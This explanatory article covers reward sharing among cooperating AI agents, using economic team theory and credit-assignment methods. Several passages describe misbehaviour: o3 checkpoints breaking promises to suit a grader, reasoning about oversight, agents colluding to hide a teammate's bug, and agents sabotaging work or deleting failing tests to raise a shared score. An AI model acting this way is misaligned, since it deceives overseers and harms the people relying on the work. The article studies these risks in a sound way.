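# Reward sharing among cooperating AI agents: credit, blame and collusion

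## What pooled rewards are and whom they affect

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading files, running code or sending messages. Developers increasingly set several agents to work on one task, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more work in shared codebases and markets. These teams vary widely in size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude that built a C compiler together, and a system from the Chinese company Moonshot that runs up to 300 sub-agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked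 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Whoever trains such a team has to decide whether to reward each agent's own work or the team's result.

### Individual, divided and copied reward

For example, a team of five agents, A to E, might build a booking system for a clinic, with each agent writing one module. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, tests the finished program on the clinic's behalf, and the team earns one point for each test the program passes. The team earns 50 points: 14 from A's module, 12 from B's, 11 from C's, 9 from D's and 4 from E's.

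An individual reward depends only on what the agent receiving it did, so A receives 14 and E receives 4. A pooled reward depends on the team's result and can be either divided or copied. A divided reward splits the total among the members, equally in this example, while a copied reward gives every member the whole total.

| Agent | Individual | Divided | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 50 |
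| B | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 50 |
| E | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Sum | 50 | 50 | 250 |

Now suppose E repairs its module and five more tests pass. With individual rewards, E gains 5 and the others gain nothing. With a divided reward, every agent gains 1, and with a copied reward, every agent gains 5.

A company that earns 50 cannot pay out 250, which is one reason economists mostly study divided pay. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), for example, analyses free riding, the tendency of members to contribute less than they would if they received the full value of their contribution. In machine learning, the reward is a number used in a calculation, so every agent can receive a full copy. The standard mathematical model of a cooperating team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), includes this copying. It specifies a set of agents,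 the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, what each agent can observe, the probability that a given joint action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function *R*, whose output every agent receives. The more general Markov game gives each agent *i* its own reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, so the agents' interests can conflict.

The 50 points in the example are a sum over modules, but real team rewards are often calculated differently. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains groups of small language models that have no leader and no assigned roles. The team reward is zero unless at least one agent reaches the correct answer, in which case it is 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of the team's text allowance that its members used. A team of five that succeeds after using half its allowance scores 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and each of the five agents receives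 0.875. *s³* avoids a sum over agents because it would make a larger team worth more merely for being larger, and an average because it would reward each agent for being right itself.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains an organisation in which a chief agent hires up to eight specialists. It adds together every reward that any member collects along the way and applies the total to all of them. The software could keep a separate reward stream for each agent, so giving everyone the same total is a design choice. Other systems mix shared and individual rewards. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) multiplies the team reward by a weight and adds a local reward for the agent's own role. When one agent writes code and another writes tests, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. With a weight of one half, agent A in the example would receive 25 for the team's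 50 points plus 14 for its own module, or 39 in all. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected, fifteen use some mixture of reward types, ten use a purely shared reward and four use a purely individual one. Zhang picked the works by hand, so the counts are only a rough guide to practice.

### How a reward changes a learning agent

Rewards usually affect an AI agent through reinforcement learning. The agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model's actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up its reasoning, code and messages. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its policy. The agent attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt. Training then shifts the weights so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely in similar situations, and those that preceded a low reward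 become less likely.

"High" here means high compared with other attempts. Jha and colleagues let eight separate teams attempt the same problem and compute for each team an advantage, which is roughly

(the team's reward − the mean of the eight rewards) ÷ the standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Suppose eight teams build the booking system. Two earn 50, four earn 40 and two earn 30, so the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. Each 50-point team then has an advantage of about +1.4, each 40-point team has 0, and each 30-point team has about −1.4. The update applies a team's advantage to every token its members wrote. If E spent the whole session idling in a team that earned 50, the update makes E's idling a little more likely. Over many comparisons this partly corrects itself, because if idling is equally common in good and bad teams, updates make it less likely about as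 often as they make it more likely. Credit assignment methods try to reduce this error further by estimating how much each agent's actions contributed.

Dividing every reward by five, so that the teams' members receive 10, 8 or 6 instead of 50, 40 or 30, lowers the mean to 8 and the standard deviation to about 1.4 but leaves the advantages unchanged. For agents that learn by this kind of comparison, an equal share of the team's reward is therefore practically the same training signal as a full copy. The two differ once the reward includes something that isn't shared, such as a charge to each agent for its own computing time. With an equal share, E would then receive a fifth of the benefit of its extra work but bear the whole charge for it, like an employee who works harder for a bonus that everyone shares. The scheme of Jha and colleagues has no such individual charge, because the charge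 for text falls on the team as a whole.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

In economic theory, an incentive is mostly a reward that people foresee and take into account when they choose what to do. An employee who hears that bonuses will now depend on the team's result may work differently the next day, before any bonus is paid. When machine-learning researchers say that a reward "incentivises" some behaviour, they often mean only that training under that reward makes the behaviour more common, which can happen without the agent foreseeing anything.

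Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that people habitually confuse the reward used to train an agent with the agent's goal. In the essay's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot drops rubbish into a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot doesn't need to think about the button for this to work, so there is no particular reason to expect it to seize the button after training. The argument is strongest for systems that have no concept of reward when training starts. Language models do not fit that description well, because they have been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins.

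There is also direct evidence that some of them take their score into account. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. A policy that merely repeated what past rewards had reinforced would have no obvious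 reason to respond to documents about the grader, so the late checkpoint had acquired something like the employee's incentive.

It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. Such reasoning became more common over o3's training, but in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they confirmed it in only about 0.01% of conversations. That figure includes only written reasoning, and a model can act on a view about its grader without writing it down.

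Good behaviour in training does not reveal which kind of incentive produced it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats reinforcement learning as a selection process in which patterns inside the model gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Quite different motives can produce the rewarded behaviour. An agent on the clinic's project might report bugs because it is disposed to write sound software, or because it expects the grader to penalise unreported bugs. The two agents behave alike as long as the grader penalises unreported bugs, but differently when it stops checking or when a teammate offers something in return for silence.

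How far results about people carry over to AI agents depends on whether the agents reason about their scores. If a theorem or an experiment relies on people anticipating their pay, it applies fairly directly to agents that do, and such agents could respond to a new reward scheme on first reading about it. A new scheme affects other agents only through training. For them, the human result is a guide to where training might lead, provided that the agents happen to try the relevant behaviour and it earns them more. For example, concealment of bugs can spread without any agent planning it, if silence preceded high rewards more often than candour did. In most deployed systems the weights no longer change, so a "reward" promised to the agents at that stage is only a sentence in their instructions.

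### Copies of one model

Economic theory assumes that the members of a team are separate people with separate interests, but AI agents in a team are often copies of a single model. In the system of Jha and colleagues, all the agents share one policy and differ only in what each has seen and done so far. The chief and specialists of Zarov and colleagues also run on identical weights, and only the role description and work history in its context make an agent a specialist. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool, in which successful roles influence every later agent. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also uses one model for every member of the team, though it attaches rewards to particular parts of a message rather than only to the team's result.

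Other arrangements are possible. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares training rules that use one shared policy, add a small set of extra weights for each role, or give each agent its own full model. Zarov and colleagues note that Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, and leaves the sub-agents' weights frozen. A team reward then shapes only the orchestrator. Zhang could establish from public documents how agent teams run in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but not whether the agents are trained to work together.

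With shared weights, it is hard to say what "E's own interest" could refer to. E's 4 points enter an update that changes A, B, C and D just as much as E, and the next session starts with five new copies. Copies of one model can still work against each other, because the policy they share can contain the rule "look after your own score". Suppose that rewards are individual and that agents who keep a useful discovery to themselves tend to score higher than those who stop to explain it. The update then strengthens withholding in the shared weights, and all five copies withhold, although the team does worse as a result.

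Interests can also differ because the agents act for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, study agents that each serve their own user while sharing a computing budget, codebase or group food order. Two such agents may have identical weights but opposed instructions. So anyone making a claim about an agent's interest has to specify whether it concerns the score of one copy in one session, the weights that all copies share, or the wishes of the person the agent acts for.

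### Credit, detection and collusion

In the example, the 50 points come from the overseer's tests, so they are only an estimate of the program's worth. If D's module contains a fault that loses one booking in a thousand and no test covers it, the clinic gets a program worth less than 50 points. During training, the overseer may also assign the scores used to update the agents. After training, it may only accept the work, reject it or raise an alarm. The overseer usually sees only part of what the team does, and how much the members see of one another depends on the design. The agents of Jha and colleagues never see each other's reasoning and know only what teammates choose to tell them, whereas those of Zarov and colleagues can read any teammate's full record.

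Pooling the reward raises three questions: how much each agent's actions contributed to the result (credit), whether anyone can tell which agent's work is defective (detection), and whether the agents will act together against the overseer's purpose, for instance by hiding D's fault (collusion).

These problems are separate, and solving one does not necessarily solve the others. An exact division of credit for the 50 points would still give D full marks, because the fault did not affect the score. Training can also go well without any division of credit, since averages over thousands of sessions may favour careful work even when nobody can tell who broke the program in a particular session. Knowing who caused a fault does not prevent collusion either. B may have found the fault and know that D caused it. If reporting it would lower the team's score by 10 points, a copied reward falls from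 50 to 40 for every member, including B. B then has a reason to help D repair the module before the overseer looks, and to keep quiet if the repair would take too long. Under individual rewards, B loses nothing by reporting D but also gains nothing by reading D's code, so the fault may well go unnoticed.

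## Free riding when a team divides its pay

Pooling affects an agent's reasons to work as well as its reasons to report faults. Suppose each of the five agents building the clinic's booking system can either work or idle. Working costs an agent 4 and adds 10 to the team's output, whatever the others do. If all five work, output is 50, and under an equal division each agent receives 10 and keeps 6 after its cost. If only E idles, output falls to 40 and each agent receives 8. E keeps all 8, while the four that worked keep 4 each. However many teammates work, working costs an agent 4 and raises its pay by only 2, a fifth of the 10 it adds. So all five idle and receive nothing, although each could have kept 6 if all had worked.

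One might hope that a cleverer division would solve this. Holmstrom proved that, under fairly general conditions, none does.

### Holmstrom's theorem

In the model, agent *i* chooses an effort *a<sub>i</sub>* at a cost *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*). The efforts of all *n* agents determine the output *x*, and agent *i* receives a payment *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). The theorem has five main premises:

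- Effort is hidden. If the team could observe it, the members could simply agree to pay 10 for an effort and nothing for idling.
- Only joint output is visible. If someone could also see that E's module passes no tests, E's payment could depend on E's own work, as it does with an individual reward.
- The members receive the whole output, however large or small it turns out to be. Economists call this budget balance. It rules out penalising the team as a whole, because whatever one member loses, the others gain.
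- Each agent cares about its payment minus its cost and values every extra unit of money equally. Economists call such an agent risk neutral.
- Each agent chooses its effort alone. Full effort therefore has to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

Luck plays no part in the model. When output falls short, everyone can infer that somebody slacked, but nobody can tell who.

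The short form of the proof compares two conditions. The team as a whole does best when each agent works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it adds to output:

*v<sub>i</sub>*′(*a<sub>i</sub>*) = ∂*x*/∂*a<sub>i</sub>*

An agent looking after itself counts only the part of the extra output that it receives, so it stops where

*v<sub>i</sub>*′(*a<sub>i</sub>*) = *s<sub>i</sub>*′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*a<sub>i</sub>*

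The two agree only if *s<sub>i</sub>*′(*x*) = 1, meaning that each agent receives the whole of every extra unit. But under budget balance, the agents' shares of an extra unit add up to 1, so with two or more agents they can't all equal 1.

This version covers only payments that change smoothly with output. The full proof also covers payments that jump, and the example shows how. Suppose a rule made all five agents work. If one idled, output would fall from 50 to 40, but nobody could tell from the output which agent had idled. To deter all five from idling, the rule must therefore pay each agent at least 4 less at an output of 40 than at 50. Total pay would then fall by at least 20, but budget balance requires it to fall by exactly 10, the same amount as output.

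An unequal division can get some of the work done. An agent makes the effort if its share is at least 40%, so fixed shares can motivate two of the five agents but never three. In a team of two with equal shares, both agents would make the effort, since each would receive 5 for an effort that costs 4. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found more generally that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. US survey data on employment fitted that prediction.

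The theorem itself also has exceptions. *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, by Legros and Matthews, gives an exact test for whether a team can sustain full effort while paying out everything it produces. The team in the example fails, by the same arithmetic as the proof, because its five agents' savings from idling total 20, which exceeds the 10 that a single idler destroys. Many teams with a limited set of actions pass. If idling by A, B, C, D or E reduced the team's output by 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 respectively, the size of the shortfall would identify a lone idler, and the rule could give that agent's share to the others. Teams whose output depends on the scarcest contribution can pass too. If the clinic had no use for a program with a module missing, a lone idler would bring output to zero and lose its own 10. The theorem applies best when contributions add up and one agent's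 idling affects output in much the same way as another's.

### Paying only for the full result

Holmstrom's remedy is to give up budget balance. An outsider promises each member 10 if output reaches 50 and nothing otherwise, and keeps whatever the members don't receive. An agent that idles while the others work now saves 4 but loses 10, so full effort is an equilibrium. If everyone works, the outsider receives nothing. Any payment above 4 per member would also work, so the payments need not use up the output. Holmstrom saw this as a reason that firms with an outside owner might have an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work.

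The outsider makes the threat believable. Rasmusen (1987) pointed out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that members who had just produced 40 would rather tear up the contract and share the 40 than discard it. If they foresee this, the threat deters no one. An outsider with a claim on the 40 will oppose tearing up the contract.

However, everyone idling is also an equilibrium. If even one teammate idles, an agent's effort costs it 4 and earns nothing. Working is worthwhile only if the agent believes the chance that all four teammates work is above 40%, which means about 80% for each if they decide independently. In *Monitoring Team Members*, Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022) studied how a firm should respond to this kind of uncertainty when it can measure both individual and team performance. They found that the firm typically pays some workers solely on individual performance, even though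 this ignores useful information about them.

Ruling out the outcome in which everyone idles usually costs money. Georgiadis analyses a project with two workers whose efforts reinforce each other in *Module 8*, a set of lecture notes on incentive contracts. Suppose that effort costs each worker 4 and that the project succeeds 20% of the time if neither works, 40% if one does and 80% if both do. A bonus of 10 for success is just enough for a worker who expects the other to work, because effort then raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If the worker expects the other to idle, effort adds only 20 points and the bonus is too small. The employer can make both working the only equilibrium by raising one worker's bonus to 20, which is enough for that worker to make the effort regardless, and leaving the other's at 10. The employer can pay less if the second worker sees what the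 first does before choosing. The first worker then needs a bonus of only about 6.7, because idling would lead the second to idle too.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, objected that the outsider has an incentive problem of its own. In the example, it receives nothing when the team succeeds and 40 when one agent idles, so it can offer E a bribe of 7 to idle. E prefers 7 to the 6 it would have kept by working, the outsider is left with 33, and A, B, C and D get nothing for their work. Agents that suspect such a deal have little reason to work. Eswaran and Kotwal used this to explain why firms rely more on active supervision than on such schemes, even though supervision uses up resources. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied with a way of paying the outsider that removes its reason to cheat. The objection therefore applies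 to the simple scheme, in which the outsider keeps whatever the team forfeits, but it does not rule out every scheme that uses an outsider.

Noise is perhaps the more serious problem in practice. Suppose that each agent's effort succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise adds nothing. If everyone works, the team reaches 50 only 59% of the time and goes unpaid the rest of the time. The agents still work, because each agent's expected payment of 5.9 exceeds the cost of 4. At a success rate of 80%, the expected payment drops to 3.3 and they stop, although each effort would still add 8 on average.

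A more lenient target doesn't solve this. Suppose efforts succeed 90% of the time and the outsider pays each agent 8 whenever output reaches 40. A hard-working team meets this target 92% of the time, but a team with one idler still meets it 66% of the time. An effort raises the agent's expected payment by only about 2.1, roughly what the agent would gain from an equal division, so free riding returns.

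### Penalties that stay inside the team

The theorem also depends on risk neutrality. Rasmusen showed that a team of sufficiently risk-averse agents can reach full effort without an outsider, because it can punish its members with a lottery and still pay out everything. Under Rasmusen's scapegoat contract, when output is low, one randomly chosen member loses and the others share the proceeds. Under the massacre contract, everyone loses except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything.

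To see the difference, imagine agents that value a sum of money at its square root, so that 40 is worth only twice as much to them as 10. Let an effort be as unwelcome as a pay cut from 10 to 6. Working for a payment of 10 is then worth √6, or 2.45. An agent that idles causes an output of 40 and has to face the lottery:

| What happens to the 40 | Average payment | Value to the idler |
|---|---|---|
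| Equal division, 8 each | 8 | 2.83 |
| Scapegoat: one agent gets 0, four get 10 | 8 | 2.53 |
| Massacre: four agents get 0, one gets 40 | 8 | 1.26 |

Only the massacre contract brings the value of idling below 2.45. This agrees with Rasmusen's general result that the massacre contract can sustain full effort whenever any contract that pays out the whole output can. With heavier fines, such lotteries work on a wider range of agents.

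Rasmusen acknowledged the scheme's limits. The model has no noise, and with noise a massacre would often punish teams that had worked hard. Other equilibria with low effort may exist alongside the good one. The members would also all prefer to cancel the lottery after a bad result, so they have to hold it at once, or even before they know the output. After the draw, the winners will block any attempt to cancel it. The scheme does avoid the weakness that Eswaran and Kotwal identified, because nobody outside the team profits from a failure.

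These lotteries suit most trained agents poorly. Reinforcement learning ordinarily favours whatever raises the average reward, and all three rows of the table have the same average. An agent trained under a massacre contract would get a noisier reward signal than under equal division, but about the same incentive to idle. The lottery could deter an agent that reads about the scheme and has learned something like human caution, but that would depend on the particular model.

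Penalties can also stay inside the team if some members' effort is visible to others. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, proved that in a team of three or more it is enough for one member to see what one other member did and report on it. The following payments, worked out from Miller's rule, would suit the example if A can see B.

| Output and A's report | A | B | C, D and E, each |
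|---|---|---|---|
| 50, "B worked" | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 40, "B idled" | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 40, "B worked" | 0.8 | 39.2 | 0 |

The payments always add up to the output. A must report before it learns the output. If B idles, A expects 40 and earns slightly more by saying so. If C idles, A truthfully clears B, and C, D and E get nothing. Every agent therefore does better by working. The scheme needs at least three members because the money taken from suspects must go to someone who isn't a suspect.

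It is also rather fragile. If A idles, its best report is a false accusation against B, though even then A keeps less than it would have by working. When everyone has worked, A earns 11 whether or not it accuses B, but a false accusation would raise the payments to C, D and E from 10 to 13 each, so they could afford to reward A for making one.

### When every agent receives the full reward

Georgiadis shows that a smooth scheme can fully solve Holmstrom's problem only if each agent receives the entire output minus a fixed fee. With a fee of 40, each of the five agents receives 10 when output is 50. An agent's effort raises its own pay by 10 whatever its teammates do, so everyone idling is no longer an equilibrium. The scheme is awkward when the rewards are money, because at an output of 20 every agent owes the outsider 20. The outsider also gains 4 from each point of output that the team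 loses, which gives it a reason to sabotage the work.

Copying the team's reward to each agent is the same scheme without the fee. An agent's effort brings it 10 at a cost of 4, so it no longer has this reason to free ride. No outsider has to supply the extra money, and nobody keeps what a failing team forfeits. Groves (1973) asked in *Incentives in Teams* how to induce the members of an organisation to behave as if they formed a team, which economic theory then defined as a group with a single common goal. Copying the reward gives agents such a goal directly, at least in their training signal.

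The meaning of the cost of 4 is less obvious. Effort tires people and takes time they would rather spend on other things. A language model has a comparable cost only if its reward or instructions penalize effort, for example by charging for computing time or the tokens it writes. The result then depends on who bears the charge. The table shows how much an effort that adds 10 to output changes the agent's own reward.

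| Who bears the charge of 4 | Divided reward | Copied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +2 | +10 |
| The team, before the reward is shared or copied | +1.2 | +6 |
| The agent alone | −2 | +6 |

Free riding appears only when each agent is charged for its own effort and the team's reward is either divided among the agents or copied to each with a small enough weight. For example, if each agent receives a copy multiplied by 0.3, an effort that adds 10 to the team's reward brings the agent 3, but the agent is charged 4. Charging the team as a whole, as Jha and colleagues do, avoids the problem whether the reward is divided or copied.

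Identical copies of one model can also learn to free ride. Training rules commonly credit each agent's actions with that agent's own reward. Under such a rule, idling earns E 2 more on average than working, so the update strengthens idling in all five agents. The update leaves out the 8 that E's effort would have brought to the other four.

An agent may also free ride because helping a teammate would mean giving up reward for its own work. For example, a mixed scheme might give each agent half the team's score plus the score of its own module. E has time either to fix its own module, which would make 6 more tests pass, or to help D with its module, which would make 10 more pass. Fixing its own module earns E 3 + 6 = 9, while helping D earns it only 5. E therefore neglects the more valuable job, even though the scheme deducts nothing for either job. Something similar can happen after training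 if each agent works for a different user, as in the settings that Paliskara and colleagues study. An agent told to save its user's tokens has a reason to leave the shared work to others.

All-or-nothing rewards bring back the risk that everyone idles. Suppose each agent receives a copy of the full 50 if all five work and nothing otherwise, and working costs each agent 4. An agent that expects a teammate to idle will idle too. Copying the reward still makes it easier to get everyone working, because an agent needs only about 53% confidence that each teammate will work, compared with 80% when the prize was 10.

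An agent can be idle without free riding. If four agents have already found the answer to a problem and a fifth attempt would add 1 to the expected score but incur an effort penalty of 4, the team is better off if the fifth agent does nothing. An agent may also idle because training mistakenly credited it with its teammates' work, which can happen even when there is no penalty for effort.

### Team pay when the designer doesn't know the options

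So far the agents have had only two options, both known to the designer of the reward, but real agents find others. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if the target is already met or out of reach, the salesperson may delay sales to get a head start on the next bonus. Pay that rises by the same amount with every sale gives no reason to do this. The lecture concerns a single worker, but the team target of 50 has the same weakness, because an agent has no reason to finish its own module once it learns that a teammate's has failed.

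Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, extended this approach to groups. Their designer knows some of the agents' possible actions but suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely any of them is. The designer therefore judges a contract by its guarantee, the worst result across all sets of actions that include the known ones. Their main conclusion is that a contract with a good guarantee has to align the members' interests, so that when one agent's pay rises, nobody else's falls, and the payments move together in fixed proportion.

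The argument needs several assumptions, which Dai and Toikka (2017) set out in the working version of the paper. All parties are risk neutral, and payments to the agents cannot be negative. The agents know all the available actions, choose once and cannot monitor one another. The designer knows every possible outcome and what each is worth, and can base pay only on the outcome, not on anything the agents report. If there are several equilibria, the agents play the one that is best for the designer, which sets aside the worry about everyone idling.

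A tournament between two agents shows why misaligned pay fails. The agent with the higher output wins a bonus, and the two split it if they tie. Each agent also has a free action that the designer did not foresee, such as sabotaging the other's work or taking credit for it. An agent that cheats in this way while the other works honestly is sure to win the whole bonus. If both cheat, they produce nothing, tie at zero and get half the bonus each. Honest work by both cannot be an equilibrium, because at least one agent expects no more than half the bonus and would gain by cheating. Once one agent cheats, the other's best reply is to cheat as well. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to cheat, and the designer pays the full bonus but gets no output.

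Dai and Toikka proved that similar traps exist for every contract that fails to align the agents. For a designer who keeps the profit, such a contract guarantees no more than paying the agents nothing. If the agents must receive the whole output, giving each a fixed share provides the best guarantee. Individual rewards also fail to align the agents. In the clinic's project, an agent paid for its own module's tests might get a teammate's working code counted as its own, or might change a shared file so that its module passes and another's breaks. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, showed that a designer with this kind of ignorance should link agents' pay even when their work is quite separate.

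Agents paid fixed shares can still free ride, and the guarantee can be very small. When idling is free, calculating it means dividing each agent's cost by its share, subtracting the results from output, and finding the known combination of efforts that gives the highest total. With equal shares among five agents, a cost of 4 counts as 20, more than the 10 that the effort adds, so the guarantee is zero. The best fixed split in the example gives the entire output to one agent, which guarantees 6 of the 30 that the team could have earned after costs. If an effort cost 1 instead of 4, equal shares would guarantee 25 of a possible 45, and if it cost nothing they would guarantee the full 50. The case for dividing a reward is therefore strongest for agents with little or no private cost.

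Copied rewards do better still. When an agent changes its action, its reward minus its own cost changes by exactly as much as the team's output minus everyone's costs. The best plan for the team is therefore always an equilibrium, whatever additional actions the agents turn out to have. In the example, this guarantees the whole 30. Like Dai and Toikka's results, this guarantee applies only to the best equilibrium, and learning agents may settle on a worse one.

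Holmstrom's 1982 paper instead recommends using any measurement that carries information about what an agent did, including comparisons with other agents. The recommendations differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the designer knows. Holmstrom's designer knows what the agents can do and only has to infer what they did, so every extra measurement helps. Dai and Toikka's designer doesn't know everything the agents can do, so an agent might manipulate an extra measurement at a teammate's expense. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, reviewed five decades of this theory and concluded that either collective pay or relative evaluation can be best, depending on the organisation. Dai and Toikka's assumption seems more realistic for AI agents that can edit shared code and each other's tests, and whose full range of actions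 nobody has listed.

Their assumption that the designer knows what each outcome is worth is much harder to accept. In the clinic's project, the designer sees a test score that doesn't reflect D's fault. Aligned pay removes the agents' reasons to act against one another, but the model doesn't include actions that raise everybody's score and leave the clinic worse off. If the agents find such an action, such as deleting a failing test, a shared reward gives all five a reason to take it.

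## Working out each member's credit

A copied reward gives an agent every reason to work if effort carries no penalty, but it provides little information about which of the agent's actions helped. Agent E receives the same 50 points whether its module was excellent or its teammates made up for a poor one, so training has to infer E's contribution from a number that mostly reflects other agents' work.

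### Noise from teammates

Suppose the team's reward is the sum of *n* contributions that vary independently from one attempt to the next, each with variance σ². The variance of the total is then *n*σ², and the only part of it that E's contribution shares is its own σ². The correlation between E's contribution and the team's reward is therefore

σ² ÷ (σ × σ√*n*) = 1/√*n*

The correlation between E and the reward is about 0.45 for five agents and 0.1 for a hundred. Squaring it gives the share of the reward's variation that comes from E, which is a fifth with five agents and a hundredth with a hundred.

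The noise matters because training distinguishes good actions from bad ones by comparing attempts. Suppose each contribution has a standard deviation of 3 points, and E adds 2 points on average by testing its code before handing it in. With an individual reward, the benefit of testing reaches twice its standard error after about 18 attempts with testing and 18 without. With a copied reward, this takes about 90 attempts of each kind in a team of five, and 1,800 in a team of a hundred. Zhang calls this problem credit diffusion.

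The extra noise matters less when the agents are copies of one model. If all five agents share weights and each decides separately whether to test, every attempt supplies five decisions to learn from. This offsets the noise, so the number of attempts needed stays roughly constant as the team grows. With individual scores, the agents would still need only a fifth as many attempts, because each decision would have its own result. The extra decisions help less when the agents have different roles, since a planner's decisions reveal little about how to write tests.

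Real contributions are rarely independent. If the clinic's specification is vague, all five modules get worse. Comparing several teams on the same task removes much of the effect of this shared bad luck, but E's signal still includes the luck of A, B, C and D.

### The original lazy agents

A poor reward signal can stop an agent from learning anything useful. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, trained pairs of agents in small mazes. When a single learner controlled both agents, it often ended up with one active agent and one "lazy" one. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from exploring. When the agents learned separately, each received what Sunehag and colleagues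 called spurious rewards, which came from things its teammate had done out of its sight.

A lazy agent idles because training has not produced a policy that helps the team, even though helping would raise the agent's own reward. It looks like a free rider from the outside, but only a free rider saves a private cost by idling.

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was value decomposition. Many reinforcement learners keep a value function *Q*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. For a team of *d* agents, Sunehag and colleagues assumed that this value is roughly a sum with one term for each agent:

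*Q*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h<sub>d</sub>*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>d</sub>*) ≈ *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *Q<sub>d</sub>*(*h<sub>d</sub>*, *a<sub>d</sub>*)

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is what agent *i* has observed and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its action. Nobody specifies the individual terms. Training adjusts them all to bring their sum closer to the team's reward. Because the agents' actions vary separately, the terms gradually come to reflect what each agent adds. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This also maximises the sum, so the agents need no central controller. On seven two-player tasks, learners that used the decomposition clearly beat both central and fully separate learners.

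The sum is only an approximation, and it is a poor one when the value of one agent's work depends on another's.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Suppose A writes the module that sends appointment reminders, and B and C can review it. The module passes 6 tests if nobody reviews it. It passes 10 if B, C or both review it, because B and C would find the same bugs. Without A, there is nothing to review and no tests pass.

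The difference reward is the amount that the team would lose if one agent were missing and the others carried on:

*D<sub>i</sub>* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Agent *i*'s difference reward is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*}), where *N* is the whole group and *v* gives the score that a group achieves. In this example, the team scores 10 with all three members, 0 without A, and 10 if only one of the two reviewers, B or C, is missing. A's difference reward is therefore 10 − 0 = 10, while B's and C's are each 10 − 10 = 0. The reviewers receive no credit, although the team would lose 4 points if both were missing.

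The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies how groups divide what they produce together, avoids this by considering every smaller group as well:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all groups *S* that do not include agent *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in the group. The formula gives the average amount that agent *i* adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. With three agents, there are six such orders.

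| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values as a training signal when a team of language models succeeds. When a team fails, their method instead locates the first error. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The proposal is appealing because Shapley values give equal credit to agents that contribute equally and none to an agent that never makes a difference, and the credits add up to the team's score.

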